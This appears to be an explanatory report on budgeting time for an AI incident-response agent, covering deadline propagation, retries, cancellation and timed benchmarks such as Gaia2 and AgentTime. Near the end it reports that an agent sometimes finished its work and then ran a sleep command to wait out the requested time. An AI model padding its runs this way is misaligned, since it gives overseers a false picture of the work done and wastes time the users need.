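
The agent can avoid most of this delay by not waiting for every call. Suppose it queries ten of the shop's servers at once and needs any nine answers for its comparison. It is then delayed only if two or more calls are slow, which happens 0.4% of the time. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, describes another remedy, the hedged request. If a server is slow to answer, the program sends the same request to another server, uses whichever answer comes first and cancels the other request. Hedged requests are safe for reading a log but not for restarting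 a database.

### Four ways to divide the rest

The simplest way to divide the remaining 170 seconds is to give each stage a fixed share. *ToolMATH* (2026), which tests how well models solve mathematics problems with tools, allows 120 seconds per question and 60 seconds per tool call. If a call takes longer, the model gets an error message and carries on. The model may take up to 16 steps, but two calls that time out use up all the time for the question, so a limit on each call doesn't guarantee time for later ones. Fixed limits suit a new agent with no timing data, or an experiment that has to treat every model alike.

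Fixed percentages work badly when the deadline changes. If the shop had 150 seconds and halved each stage's time, the rollback would get 30 seconds, though it usually takes 35. Subtracting the full 130-second reserve would leave 20 seconds, enough to take a quick look and apply a decision rule the engineers wrote in advance.

A designer with good measurements can set each stage's share at a chosen percentile of that stage's delays, as in the table. *JOVE* (2026), a system that plans multi-step work for language models, applies the idea to the whole run. It requires the total time, including planning, to stay under the deadline with at least a chosen probability. Its estimates of each model's delays improve as it handles more queries. It met the deadline least often on a set of reasoning problems, whose long questions made the delays more variable.

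Setting limits by percentile works well for repetitive work with many past runs, but it gives the most time to slow and erratic stages, whether or not that time improves the result much. If the log search sometimes hung for 200 seconds, a strict percentile rule could set aside 200 seconds for it.

To avoid this, the designer can set shares by marginal value, the benefit of one more second in each stage. If 10 more seconds of reasoning would cut the expected loss by 0.8 units, and the last 10 seconds of investigation cut it by only 0.6, those 10 seconds should go to reasoning. Let Bᵢ(xᵢ) be the reduction in expected loss when stage i gets xᵢ seconds. If each extra second in a stage is worth less than the one before, the best division makes the last second equally valuable in all three stages:

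B₁′(x₁) = B₂′(x₂) = B₃′(x₃), with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 170

If that shared value is below the 0.05 units that the shop loses per second of delay, the agent should act before the 170 seconds are up.

*SARA* (2026) derives the same condition for three steps in serving a language model: processing the prompt, moving the resulting data to another machine, and writing the answer. Processing the prompt gets a larger share of the time when the total limit is tight, and the other two steps' shares grow as the limit loosens. Therefore, no fixed split, such as the 25:25:50 that *SARA* uses for comparison, can be best for every total limit.

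The condition is harder to apply to the shop's investigation, because the benefits come in steps rather than gradually. A 60-second log search may be worth nothing if it is stopped after 50 seconds, so the designer has to compare complete plans instead of the value of each extra second. Marginal value suits agents that make many similar decisions, since the designer needs many results to estimate what extra time achieves.

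The designer can also give each stage a modest share of the time and pool the rest for any stage that runs over. The shop could give the three early stages their medians, 108 seconds in total, and pool the other 62. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the three stages would finish within 170 seconds in 99.7% of runs. With separate limits of 20, 100 and 50 seconds and no sharing, at least one stage would hit its limit in 14% of runs.

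A pool suits work in which any stage might be the slow one, but an early stage can use up all the time. The shop could guard against this by ending investigation by 145 seconds, which leaves the usual 25 seconds for reasoning. *On Time, Within Budget* (2026) studies a more flexible version, in which the program manages the remaining time and money together as a job proceeds. When several subtasks are ready to run, the program decides which model each should use and how many parallel attempts to make.

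The shop sets each stage's share of the time by percentile and passes any unused time to later stages. This works like a limited pool, because investigation can use time that observation saved but not time that reasoning might save later.

### Passing the remaining time forward

To pass time forward, the designer fixes the moment when each stage has to end instead of how long it may last:

latest end of a stage = deadline − time budgets of everything that comes after it

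Investigation has to end 120 seconds after the alert. If observation takes 8 seconds, 112 are left for investigation. By the stopping rule, the agent should use the 12 seconds saved only for a check that cuts the expected loss by more than 0.6 units. If observation overruns and takes 30 seconds, investigation has 90.

The model choosing the next check also needs to know how much time remains. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 32% of their negotiations when told the remaining time at every turn, and in 4% when told only the total time.

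The limits should be in seconds, not tokens. If a model service accepts only a token limit, the designer can convert the time roughly. Barazandeh and colleagues estimate that an answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds if

n ≤ r(s − t₀)

where r is the speed in tokens per second and t₀ is the time until the first token arrives. At 40 tokens per second, with the first token after 2 seconds, the shop's 50 seconds of reasoning allow about 1,900 tokens. A clock should still end the stage, because the speed can drop partway through.

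### Giving tools and sub-agents a deadline

A tool can follow a deadline only if it receives one. The *Deadlines* documentation for gRPC, a framework that programs use to call each other, warns that gRPC sets no deadline by default, so a program can wait more or less forever for an answer.

Google recommends deadline propagation, in which the server that receives the original request sets an absolute deadline and every later call inherits it. If server A sets a deadline 30 seconds away and calls server B after 7 seconds, B has 23 seconds left. If B calls server C 4 seconds later, C has 19.

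Google also gives an example of what goes wrong without propagation. Server A gives server B 10 seconds. B takes 8 seconds to start and then gives server C a fixed 20 seconds instead of the 2 that remain. When C begins work 5 seconds later, it has 15 seconds left by its own limit, but its work is wasted because A stopped waiting 3 seconds earlier.

Suppose the shop's agent starts its log search at 14:00:30. It should give the search a deadline of 14:02:00, when investigation has to end, minus a margin. Google suggests a margin of a few hundred milliseconds for the network and for processing the reply. A sub-agent, a second agent that takes over part of the work, needs a larger margin because the main agent has to read its report. If reading takes 10 seconds, the sub-agent's deadline is 14:01:50.

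An absolute deadline works only if the clocks agree. If the log server's clock runs 5 seconds behind, the search will go on for 5 seconds too long. To avoid this, gRPC sends the time remaining instead of a clock time. In its example, a request has 2 seconds, the first server uses half a second, and the next server receives a limit of 1.5 seconds. gRPC calls this length of time a "timeout". Some versions of gRPC, including those for Java and Go, pass deadlines on by default, but C++ programmers have to switch this on.

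A program should also check the remaining time before it starts each new piece of work. At 14:01:15, the shop's agent has 45 seconds left to investigate, so it shouldn't begin a 60-second log search.

Tools that normally respond quickly should have their own, shorter limits. The server comparison usually takes 10 seconds, so the agent might allow it 20 seconds even when it has 100 left. Google describes a service with 1,000 workers and requests that normally take a tenth of a second. If 5% of the requests hang, and each can occupy a worker for 100 seconds, the service runs out of workers and about 80% of all requests fail. But if a limit is too short, the few requests that need more time will fail every time.

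### Cancelling abandoned work

Once the agent stops waiting for a piece of work, the work should stop too. Otherwise an abandoned log search could keep putting load on the shop's database while the agent is trying to restart it. gRPC automatically cancels a call on the server when its deadline passes, but the application has to stop anything it started for that call, so long jobs need to check regularly whether the call is still active. Google recommends passing cancellations to every program involved, and cancelling the remaining calls when one failure means the whole request can't succeed.

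Zuplo's *How to Design AI Agent Tools Without Polling Loops* describes a software company's assistant that used to check on a software build by calling the same tool repeatedly, with a new model call each time. The engineers moved the loop into the tool, which then checked every 5 seconds for up to 90 seconds. But the first version enforced its time limit only between checks, and the stop signal interrupted only the pauses. A slow check could therefore keep the tool running past 90 seconds, even after the user had pressed stop.

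Cancelling an action is riskier than cancelling a search. If a rollback stops halfway, some servers may run the old version of the software and some the new. Google allows an exception for resource-intensive work that saves its progress at checkpoints. The program can finish writing the next checkpoint before it checks the deadline. Similarly, the shop's rollback could stop only between groups of servers and record which groups it has finished.

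### Retrying only while there is time

Retries can multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. In Google's example, three layers each try a request up to four times, so one user click can cause 4³ = 64 attempts on a database that is already overloaded. An agent adds another layer, because the model may call the tool again after an error. The designer should allow only one layer to retry.

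*ToolMATH* blocks some repeated calls by saving each result and returning it when the model makes an identical call. This works for a calculation, but the shop's agent would get an old error rate when it needed the current one.

The waits between attempts also take time. Google recommends exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failure, with some randomness so that many programs don't retry at the same moment. Five waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds add up to 31 seconds, almost a third of the shop's investigation, before counting the attempts themselves. The agent should therefore retry only if

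time left in the stage ≥ wait + likely duration of the next attempt

Suppose the log search starts 18 seconds after the alert and fails at 68 seconds. Investigation has 52 seconds left, so another 60-second search won't fit, but a 20-second search of only the last few minutes of logs will. If the search failed because the agent lacks permission, it shouldn't retry at all. The agent should also be careful when retrying actions. If it gets no reply to its rollback command, for example, it should check the servers' current version before sending the command again, because the first one may have worked.

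*AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives similar advice for agents. It recommends setting aside an explicit part of the total time for retries and having the agent return a limited answer before the total runs out. The shop might reserve 20 of the investigation stage's 100 seconds for retries. AWS also advises against repeating a failed model call unchanged. The agent can reword the request, simplify the task, use another tool or switch to a more capable model. But if the call failed because it was too slow, a more capable model could be even slower.

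AWS recommends a cap on iterations to stop endless loops, with a separate cap for each type of task. Each iteration usually involves one model call. The agent should stop earlier if, for example, a fixed check accepts its output. A cap on iterations doesn't limit time, because a single hung tool call can last longer than ten normal iterations. AWS gives no method for dividing the rest of the time among the stages, so the shop would still need its own allocation. Some of the limited answers AWS suggests, such as a partial answer with the gaps marked, suit a user with a question better than a failing payment system.

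### Choosing a lighter mode at the start

If the full plan is unlikely to finish in time, the agent may do better to start with a smaller one. Firm-Deadline Tool Control, a method by Öztürk and Artuner (2026), does this for agents that use tools. According to Barazandeh and colleagues, it predicts whether a request can meet its deadline and chooses accordingly between a mode with many tools and one with fewer.

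*Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013) gives the mathematics for a sharp deadline. Suppose an answer is worth k before the deadline a and nothing afterwards, and that preparing the computation takes tᵣ. The expected value is then

k × P(running time ≤ a − tᵣ)

If several plans would produce equally valuable answers, the best is the one most likely to finish in the time left. Time spent on preparation reduces that chance, so the agent should choose its mode quickly, for example from a table the engineers made in advance.

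If the full plan gives a better answer, the agent has to weigh that against the risk of being late. Suppose the shop's full mode hands the investigation to a sub-agent, which runs both checks and returns nothing until it has finished. The light mode only compares the servers. Leaving out the delay that both modes share, the light mode has an expected loss of 14 units. The full mode has an expected loss of 12 units if it finishes in time, 9 from possible mistakes and 3 from the longer delay. If it is late, the safe default runs and the loss is 83 units, including the same 3 for delay, because pausing orders repairs nothing. If p is the chance that the full mode finishes in time, it is the better choice when

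12p + 83(1 − p) < 14

which means that p has to be above 97%. With the usual 170 seconds, the bell-curve estimate is 99.7%, so the agent should choose the full mode. If the alert reaches the agent 60 seconds late, 110 seconds remain, the estimate falls to about 54%, and the agent should choose the light mode.

The choice matters much less if the agent records its preferred action after each check, because it can then start the full plan and still have an action to take if the log search doesn't finish in time.

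Barazandeh and colleagues measured how much the best mode depends on the deadline. With 2.1 seconds per decision, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered in time in 98.8% of cases without reasoning and in 54.5% with it. Reasoning added 0.005 points per decision at that deadline and 0.123 points with a 60-second deadline, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns one point.

The average delay can be a poor guide to whether a particular answer will arrive in time. On hard decisions, Claude Fable 5.1's median delay rose from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 2.8 to 7.8 seconds, while models that answered without reasoning stayed near one second. An agent often can't tell how hard a decision is until it has started working on it.

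If the agent can't predict the delay well, it can request a quick answer and a reasoned one at once, then use the reasoned one if it arrives in time. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this rule by replaying recorded answers. Averaged over five deadlines, it scored 0.0077 points more per decision than using only the better mode, at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone. The gains were largest at the 2.1- and 4-second deadlines, where reasoned answers were often late, but a live test at those two deadlines was inconclusive. The shop's agent could use the rule to choose a repair, as long as it carries out only one of the two answers.

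AWS's *Core processing and reasoning pipeline optimization* recommends giving each type of task to the smallest model that does it well enough, and switching to a more capable model when the smaller model's answer has low confidence. The shop would have to fit both calls into its 50 seconds of reasoning.

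## What time limits do to the quality of agents' decisions

A time limit can make an agent's decisions worse in two ways. The agent may answer in time but with too little reasoning, or it may reason for long enough but answer too late. Researchers have measured both problems on a simulated phone and in video games.

### Errands on a simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a cab service. Human annotators wrote 800 tasks, 160 for each of five abilities. "Execution" tasks require a long series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under. "Time" tasks require actions at the right moment. In one, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

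The simulation pauses while the model generates a response, then moves the phone's own clock forward by the time the response took. A colleague's message can therefore arrive before the agent's decision takes effect, but a crashed model server doesn't distort the timing. If the agent chooses to wait, the clock jumps to the next event.

Time tasks last up to five minutes. The agent must perform each timed action between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the correct moment. For an action due "immediately", the correct moment is 2 seconds after the triggering event, so the agent has 27 seconds to respond. A checking program compares every change the agent makes with the annotators' solution, and the agent fails the task if a single change is missing, extra, too early or too late.

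GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the highest overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the Time tasks in three attempts at each. Froger and colleagues then ran the same tasks in an "instant" mode, in which generating a response takes no time on the phone's clock. GPT-5's score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The difference between the two modes shows how much each model lost by being late. Delays reduced GPT-5's success rate to zero and Claude's by about 70%. But even without delays, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of the tasks and Claude almost three-quarters, so faster servers would have solved only part of the problem.

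### General skill and timed performance

Froger and colleagues found that as some models gained general skill, their timed performance got worse, a pattern they call inverse scaling. It is clearest in GPT-5, which they tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Execution tasks | Time tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 69.2% | 0.0% |
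| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 62.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% | 0.4% |

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Extended reasoning didn't lower Claude's score on Time tasks, perhaps because Claude wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. Llama 3.3 70B did badly on both kinds of task. A strong model can fail a timed task because it is too slow, but a weak model can fail because the task is too hard for it. The models that scored best on Time tasks were fairly capable and quick.

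Across the whole benchmark, models that made more tool calls succeeded more often, which Froger and colleagues interpret as a benefit of exploring before changing anything. Models that wrote more tokens also generally did better, though Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2 did well with relatively few. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show that one model would improve if it made more calls. More capable models might simply be more persistent. If exploration does help, a deadline limits how much of it an agent can do.

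An agent might save time by making several calls at once. When GPT-5 at low effort did this, its average run on Time tasks became 207 seconds shorter, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. Both score changes are small enough to be chance. A shorter run probably doesn't help much if the model still reasons for too long just before the one action that must fall within a 30-second window.

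### Newer scores on the same tasks

These are 2025 models, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists no entries after September 2025. Its best score on Time tasks is still Claude's 8.5%.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) ran all 800 tasks with newer models in three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and Hermes). Among 15 combinations of model and program, the best score on Time tasks was 34.4%, and the best overall score was 62.8%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. GPT-5 at high effort had averaged 48.2% on the same five groups of tasks.

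In one successful run, Claude Sonnet 5 emailed four people an invitation to a film night, and their replies arrived over the next few minutes. The agent booked a cab for the first person who replied, 17.5 seconds after receiving the reply and with less than ten seconds to spare. It added the event to the calendar 12.9 seconds after the last reply.

Some of the improvement since 2025 may be due to a change in grading. The original test grades the agent when it first sends the user a message and does not count anything the agent does later. When Jung and colleagues ran Hermes with Claude Haiku 4.5 under this rule, a progress message could end the test early, and every run on the Time tasks failed, even when the agent went on to finish on time. They graded complete runs instead. Their scores also depend on how fast each model's server was, so a model's score could change without any change to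 the model.

### Games that don't wait

On the phone, an agent that reasons for too long misses a single action, but in a game that keeps moving, each slow decision also changes the situation the agent faces next. Wen and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to study this, with three games that each have easy, medium and hard versions. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if hit by a car. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who follows a script.

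Each game moves on at a fixed rate and uses a default action if the agent hasn't chosen a move in time. In Freeway and Snake, the player keeps moving in the same direction, and in Overcooked, the player stands still. The default isn't always safe, since a snake that never turns eventually hits a wall.

The Gym measures time in tokens, so that a fast server doesn't give an agent an advantage. The game advances once for every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting. On DeepSeek's own service, each token took about 0.047 seconds, so the tightest setting, 4,000 tokens, allows about three minutes per move. This is similar to the 170 seconds that the shop's agent has before it must start a repair.

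Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, to choose a move at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to plan a series of moves, taking as many game steps as it needed. AgileThinker combined the two models. The table gives average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

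| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was the best of the three when it had plenty of time and the worst when it had little. Its plans arrived too late to be useful, though its reasoning didn't get worse. In one game of Snake, the agent planned from a position that the snake had already left, then followed the plan into a wall.

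The reactive agent always answered in time, so the speed of the game didn't affect its score, but difficulty did. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In the same game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later.

### How AgileThinker's two threads work

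AgileThinker runs two threads, or lines of computation, at once. The planning thread reasons continuously about the game as it stood when that reasoning began. The reactive thread starts shortly before each move is due, reads the current state of the game and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and chooses a move. Its prompt includes a warning that the plan may be out of date. In the game of Snake described above, the unfinished plan was enough for the reactive thread to steer the snake away from the trap and towards a safer apple.

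The designer has to decide how much of each step to give the reactive thread. With only 500 tokens, it had too little time to use the plan. With too many, it finished early and missed any reasoning the planning thread produced afterwards. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the most the reactive thread wrote without a limit. The shop similarly uses the 95th percentile of each stage's delays to set its time budgets.

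AgileThinker's advantage doesn't come mainly from using more computing power. When its two threads took turns on the capacity of one instead of running in parallel, it scored 0.72 rather than 0.84 in Freeway, 0.58 rather than 0.54 in Snake, and 0.85 rather than 0.92 in Overcooked. It also had the best score in all three games when time was measured by a real clock, with six minutes per step, instead of in tokens.

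A single model did better in some settings. With 32,000 tokens per step in Snake, the planning agent scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83. In a later test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hard versions of the games, with 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent averaged 0.42 and AgileThinker 0.39. A second thread adds little when there is time to finish planning, or when there is too little time to plan anything useful.

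AgileThinker also needs to read the planning model's reasoning as the model writes it, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not allow at the time. Wen and colleagues let the reactive thread read only finished plans when they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This version scored 0.26 in Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.12 for the reactive agent and 0.05 for the planning agent. At 16,000 tokens or more, it did no better than planning alone. The shop could get around this restriction by having the investigating model write a short note after each check, which a faster model would then read.

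Wen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 write a small program to choose the moves, since a program can respond to a new situation almost instantly. The programs worked well in Freeway, where a simple search finds the best route, and scored 0.96 at 16,000 tokens per step. In Snake, they looked only a few moves ahead and never scored above 0.24. A rule that engineers write in advance, like the one the shop could use when time is very short, will therefore probably work only if the decision is simple enough to write down.

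### What happened when a limit cut off the reasoning

A simpler way to keep a reasoning model on time is to stop it when it reaches a limit. When Wen and colleagues limited DeepSeek-R1 to 4,000 tokens, its average score across the three games at medium difficulty was 0.01, far below the 0.39 of DeepSeek-V3, which didn't use extended reasoning.

R1 did badly because it usually hadn't chosen a move when the limit stopped it, so the game applied the default action and the reasoning was wasted. It made useful moves mainly when it finished reasoning before the limit. In Overcooked at medium difficulty, a limit of 8,000 tokens raised its score from zero to 0.66, compared with V3's 0.37, but in Freeway it still scored zero.

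Telling a model its limit in advance helped only when the limit was generous. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a built-in setting for the limit, scored 0.93 in Freeway with 32,000 tokens, 0.76 with 16,000, 0.09 with 8,000 and zero with 4,000. It often wrote more than the setting allowed.

### Training a model under time pressure

None of these models had been trained in an environment that kept changing while they reasoned. Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in such an environment, using Frogger and Snake and rewarding success in the games. They trained it on three of each game's four tasks and left out the fourth to test whether the skill carried over. In Frogger, for example, the training included crossing a road, and the left-out task was to cross it and come back. In the tests, the games advanced every 50 to 400 tokens, much faster than the Gym's games.

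An approach called real-time reasoning training has three parts. The first is to train the model in games that keep running while it reasons, so that its reward reflects the harm done by delay.

The second is to show the model each new state of the game as soon as it appears, even while the model is reasoning. This addresses the stale state problem, since in ordinary training the model sees a new state only after it has acted. Some existing agents do something similar but less often. Claude Code holds new notifications until its current tool call returns, then adds them to the task in progress. In tests by Jung and colleagues, 36% of the phone's notifications reached Claude Code this way.

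The third part is to start slowly and speed up. The game at first moves on every 1,600 tokens, and this interval shrinks after every 40 of the 640 training steps. At training step n, the interval is

Δ(n) = 1,600 × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, where ρ = (final interval / 1,600)^(40/640)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For a final interval of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.81, so the interval shrinks by about a fifth each time. Starting with longer intervals lets the model learn to play well before it has to play fast.

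Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time in Snake to find out what each contributed. The table shows the average reward (the maximum is 1) on the three training tasks and the unseen task.

| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | Unseen, 200 | Unseen, 100 | Unseen, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
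| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a moving game brought the largest improvement, 48 points on average, and helped at every speed. Showing new states during reasoning added 10 points, most of them on the familiar tasks at 200 tokens. At faster speeds, the model may have had too few tokens to use the new information. A gradual increase in speed added 17 points, with the largest gains at 100 tokens. The order in which parts are added matters in a test like this, since a part might have contributed more or less if it had been added earlier.

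Reasoning was useful even at the fastest speed. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model to choose moves without reasoning. The models trained to reason under time limits did at least as well as that model at every speed, and they lost less of their reward on unseen tasks.

### Why cutting off reasoning worked better after training

Schneider and colleagues also trained a version of the model whose reasoning the program cut off at the limit, forcing it to output a move. Averaged over all speeds on the unseen tasks, this version earned 61% of the maximum reward, compared with 83% for the full method and 18% for AgileThinker. In the Gym, by contrast, cutting off the reasoning had been almost useless and AgileThinker had done best.

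The most obvious reason for the difference is that the cut-off now always produced a move, whereas in the Gym it usually produced none. Training must also have helped, because the model could learn to reach a usable conclusion within the limit. DeepSeek-R1 had no such practice. AgileThinker was also at a disadvantage because Schneider and colleagues built it from a small model they had trained only in games that waited for each move. The games and speeds differed too. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each mattered.

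Forcing the model to output a move eliminated late answers, but the model still made bad moves. On the unseen Frogger task, the version with forced cut-offs won 97% of games at 400 tokens and only 28% at 200, and every loss was due to a bad move. The version trained in games that waited for its moves never lost through a bad move, but at 50 tokens it lost every game because it was still reasoning when a car hit its character. The full method won 69% of games at 50 tokens, losing 19% through late answers and 12% through bad moves.

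The model with forced cut-offs may have done worse than the full method because it never had the chance to learn the game properly. On the familiar Frogger tasks, 60% of its games ended in a bad move at the start of training and 50% at the end. With the full method, which began with long intervals, bad moves fell to almost zero.

Few companies can train their own model for incidents, but the shop can make sure the agent always gives an answer when its time runs out. A few seconds before the 50-second reasoning limit, the program can stop the model and ask it to choose between a rollback, a restart and the safe default. The shop should also compare these hurried answers with the choices the agent recorded after its last check. If the hurried answers are no better, the program can use the recorded choice and skip the extra model call.

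### From games and phones to working agents

These experiments give good reason to think that a model's score without a time limit poorly predicts how well it will do with one. The same pattern appeared on a simulated phone and in several games, with models from different companies, and Barazandeh and colleagues also found it in simulated laboratory decisions. The shop shouldn't choose a model or a level of reasoning effort from untimed scores alone.

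The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over. GPT-5's score of zero, for example, depends on the 30-second windows in the Time tasks. A model that takes 40 seconds to decide would miss most of those windows but would finish within the shop's 50 seconds of reasoning. Many Time tasks also require the agent to wait until a set moment, so they test timekeeping as well as speed. The shop's agent never has to wait before making a repair.

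The games leave out most of an incident. The player can see everything that matters, so there is nothing to investigate, and there are no slow tools. *Gaia2* includes tools, but they belong to simulated apps and probably respond much faster than a failing database.

A mistake can also do more harm in the shop than in Freeway. In Freeway, a player who gets hit starts again, and a player whose decision is late keeps moving, sometimes into a car. The shop has a safe default that limits the harm from a late decision, but a wrong repair can lose orders permanently. A model that often acts hastily could therefore do well in these games but be a bad choice for the shop, where letting the time run out would sometimes be better.

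## Making the agent keep to its limits

Under the shop's schedule, investigation ends 120 seconds after the alert and the repair starts by 170 seconds. The engineers can tell the agent these limits and trust it to keep to them, or they can run a separate program that tracks the time and stops the agent when its time runs out.

An agent that knows its time limits can plan around them, for instance by skipping a log search that won't fit, but it may lose track of time. A separate clock always enforces the limit, though it may stop the agent halfway through something useful. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tests for agents, lists the signs of a run that ended this way. The last message often announces the next step, with words such as "let me run", and the record stops before that step happens.

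A designer can combine the two methods. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent learns from its instructions that its time and its use of a paid model service are limited. It can call a tool to see how much of each is left, and the surrounding program ends the run when either runs out.

### What a separate clock guarantees

*Bounded Loops* (2026) proves an upper limit on how long a run can take. The surrounding program checks a clock before each round of work and never waits for a step longer than the time left. If the agent may work for W seconds, and the final check of its work times out after G seconds, then

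total run time ≤ W + G

The shop's agent has 230 seconds to observe, investigate, reason and act, and another 40 for verification. The run ends by 270 seconds, which leaves 30 for the safe default. Time for winding up comes out of W, so the agent can leave usable work without making the run longer. The 270-second limit holds only if verification has its own timeout.

Giving each stage its own time limit makes an overrun easier to interpret. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, sets separate limits for preparation, the agent's work and verification. Running out of time during the agent's work counts as a failed attempt, while running out during preparation or verification counts as a fault in the test equipment. Code that recovers from errors can't change either result.

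When several limits apply at once, the shortest one ends the run, and it may not be the one the designer had in mind. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage changing workloads, limited the agent's work to 43,200 seconds in one set of 15 runs. All 15 ended between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds because each request had a separate limit of 14,400 seconds. Similarly, if the shop's model service drops any request after 30 seconds, a single call can't use all 50 seconds set aside for reasoning.

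The shop's clock also has to keep running during outages of the model service, because customers' payments go on failing in the meantime. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models, stops its clock during some such outages, which is fair in an exam.

Finally, the agent shouldn't be able to change the program that times it. The shop's agent can run commands on servers, so the timing program should run on a machine where the agent has no permissions.

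### Asking agents to work for a set time

A hard limit does less damage if the agent rarely reaches it, so it matters how well agents pace themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including exam questions, software repair, web research and automated AI research. It measured how well agents work for a requested time, forecast how long a task will take, and estimate afterwards how long it took.

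To test the first skill, the researchers asked each agent to work on a task "for a full" period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one attempt to the next. The agents could check the time, but if they ran over, only a hidden limit at twice the longest time requested for that task would stop them. A timer outside the agent's isolated environment recorded how long each run lasted.

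| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Over 5% early | Over 5% late | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. When the requested time for a task was 16 times as long, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed these results only a little, so most of the difference comes from the models rather than the tools they run in.

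*AgentTime* tests whether agents work for a set time, so it counts an early finish as a miss, but one would benefit the shop, which only needs its agent to meet a deadline. The instruction to work for a set time also gave agents a reason not to stop early, so they might be late less often if asked only to finish in time. Even so, relying on Astra's pacing alone would be risky. Its median overrun was only about 15%, but 15% of the shop's 170 seconds is about 25 seconds, nearly all the time reserved for the safe default.

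Agents had the most trouble with short time limits. Of Astra's 226 late runs, 167 were on the shortest limit requested for the task. One likely reason is that an agent can react to a clock only between steps. In Claude Code, Astra's median step took 25 seconds, a third of a 75-second limit. Agents also don't always check the clock. On one chemistry question with a requested limit of 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before its first check and answered after 15 minutes.

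An agent could end on time without having used all of that time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 on-time runs in which Astra worked on tasks with tools. In 11 of them it was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. More time usually didn't improve the result. Between the shortest and longest requested times, the score stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks and rose on about a quarter.

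The shop should therefore give its agent a deadline for deciding, and let it decide sooner if it has nothing left to check. If the agent finishes its checks early but still waits out its 100 seconds of investigation, the shop loses orders for no benefit.

### Estimating time with and without a clock

An agent that can keep to a requested time may still be bad at predicting how long a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent for a forecast, then compared it with how long the agent took in a separate run with no time limit. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, although it usually came close to a requested time.

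Agents estimated time better when looking back, as long as they had evidence of the time. The researchers took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long it had worked. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. With the ordinary session record, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, Sol was wrong by a factor of 5.38, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. Much of this error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, Sol was wrong by a factor of 1.7 and Astra by 1.4.

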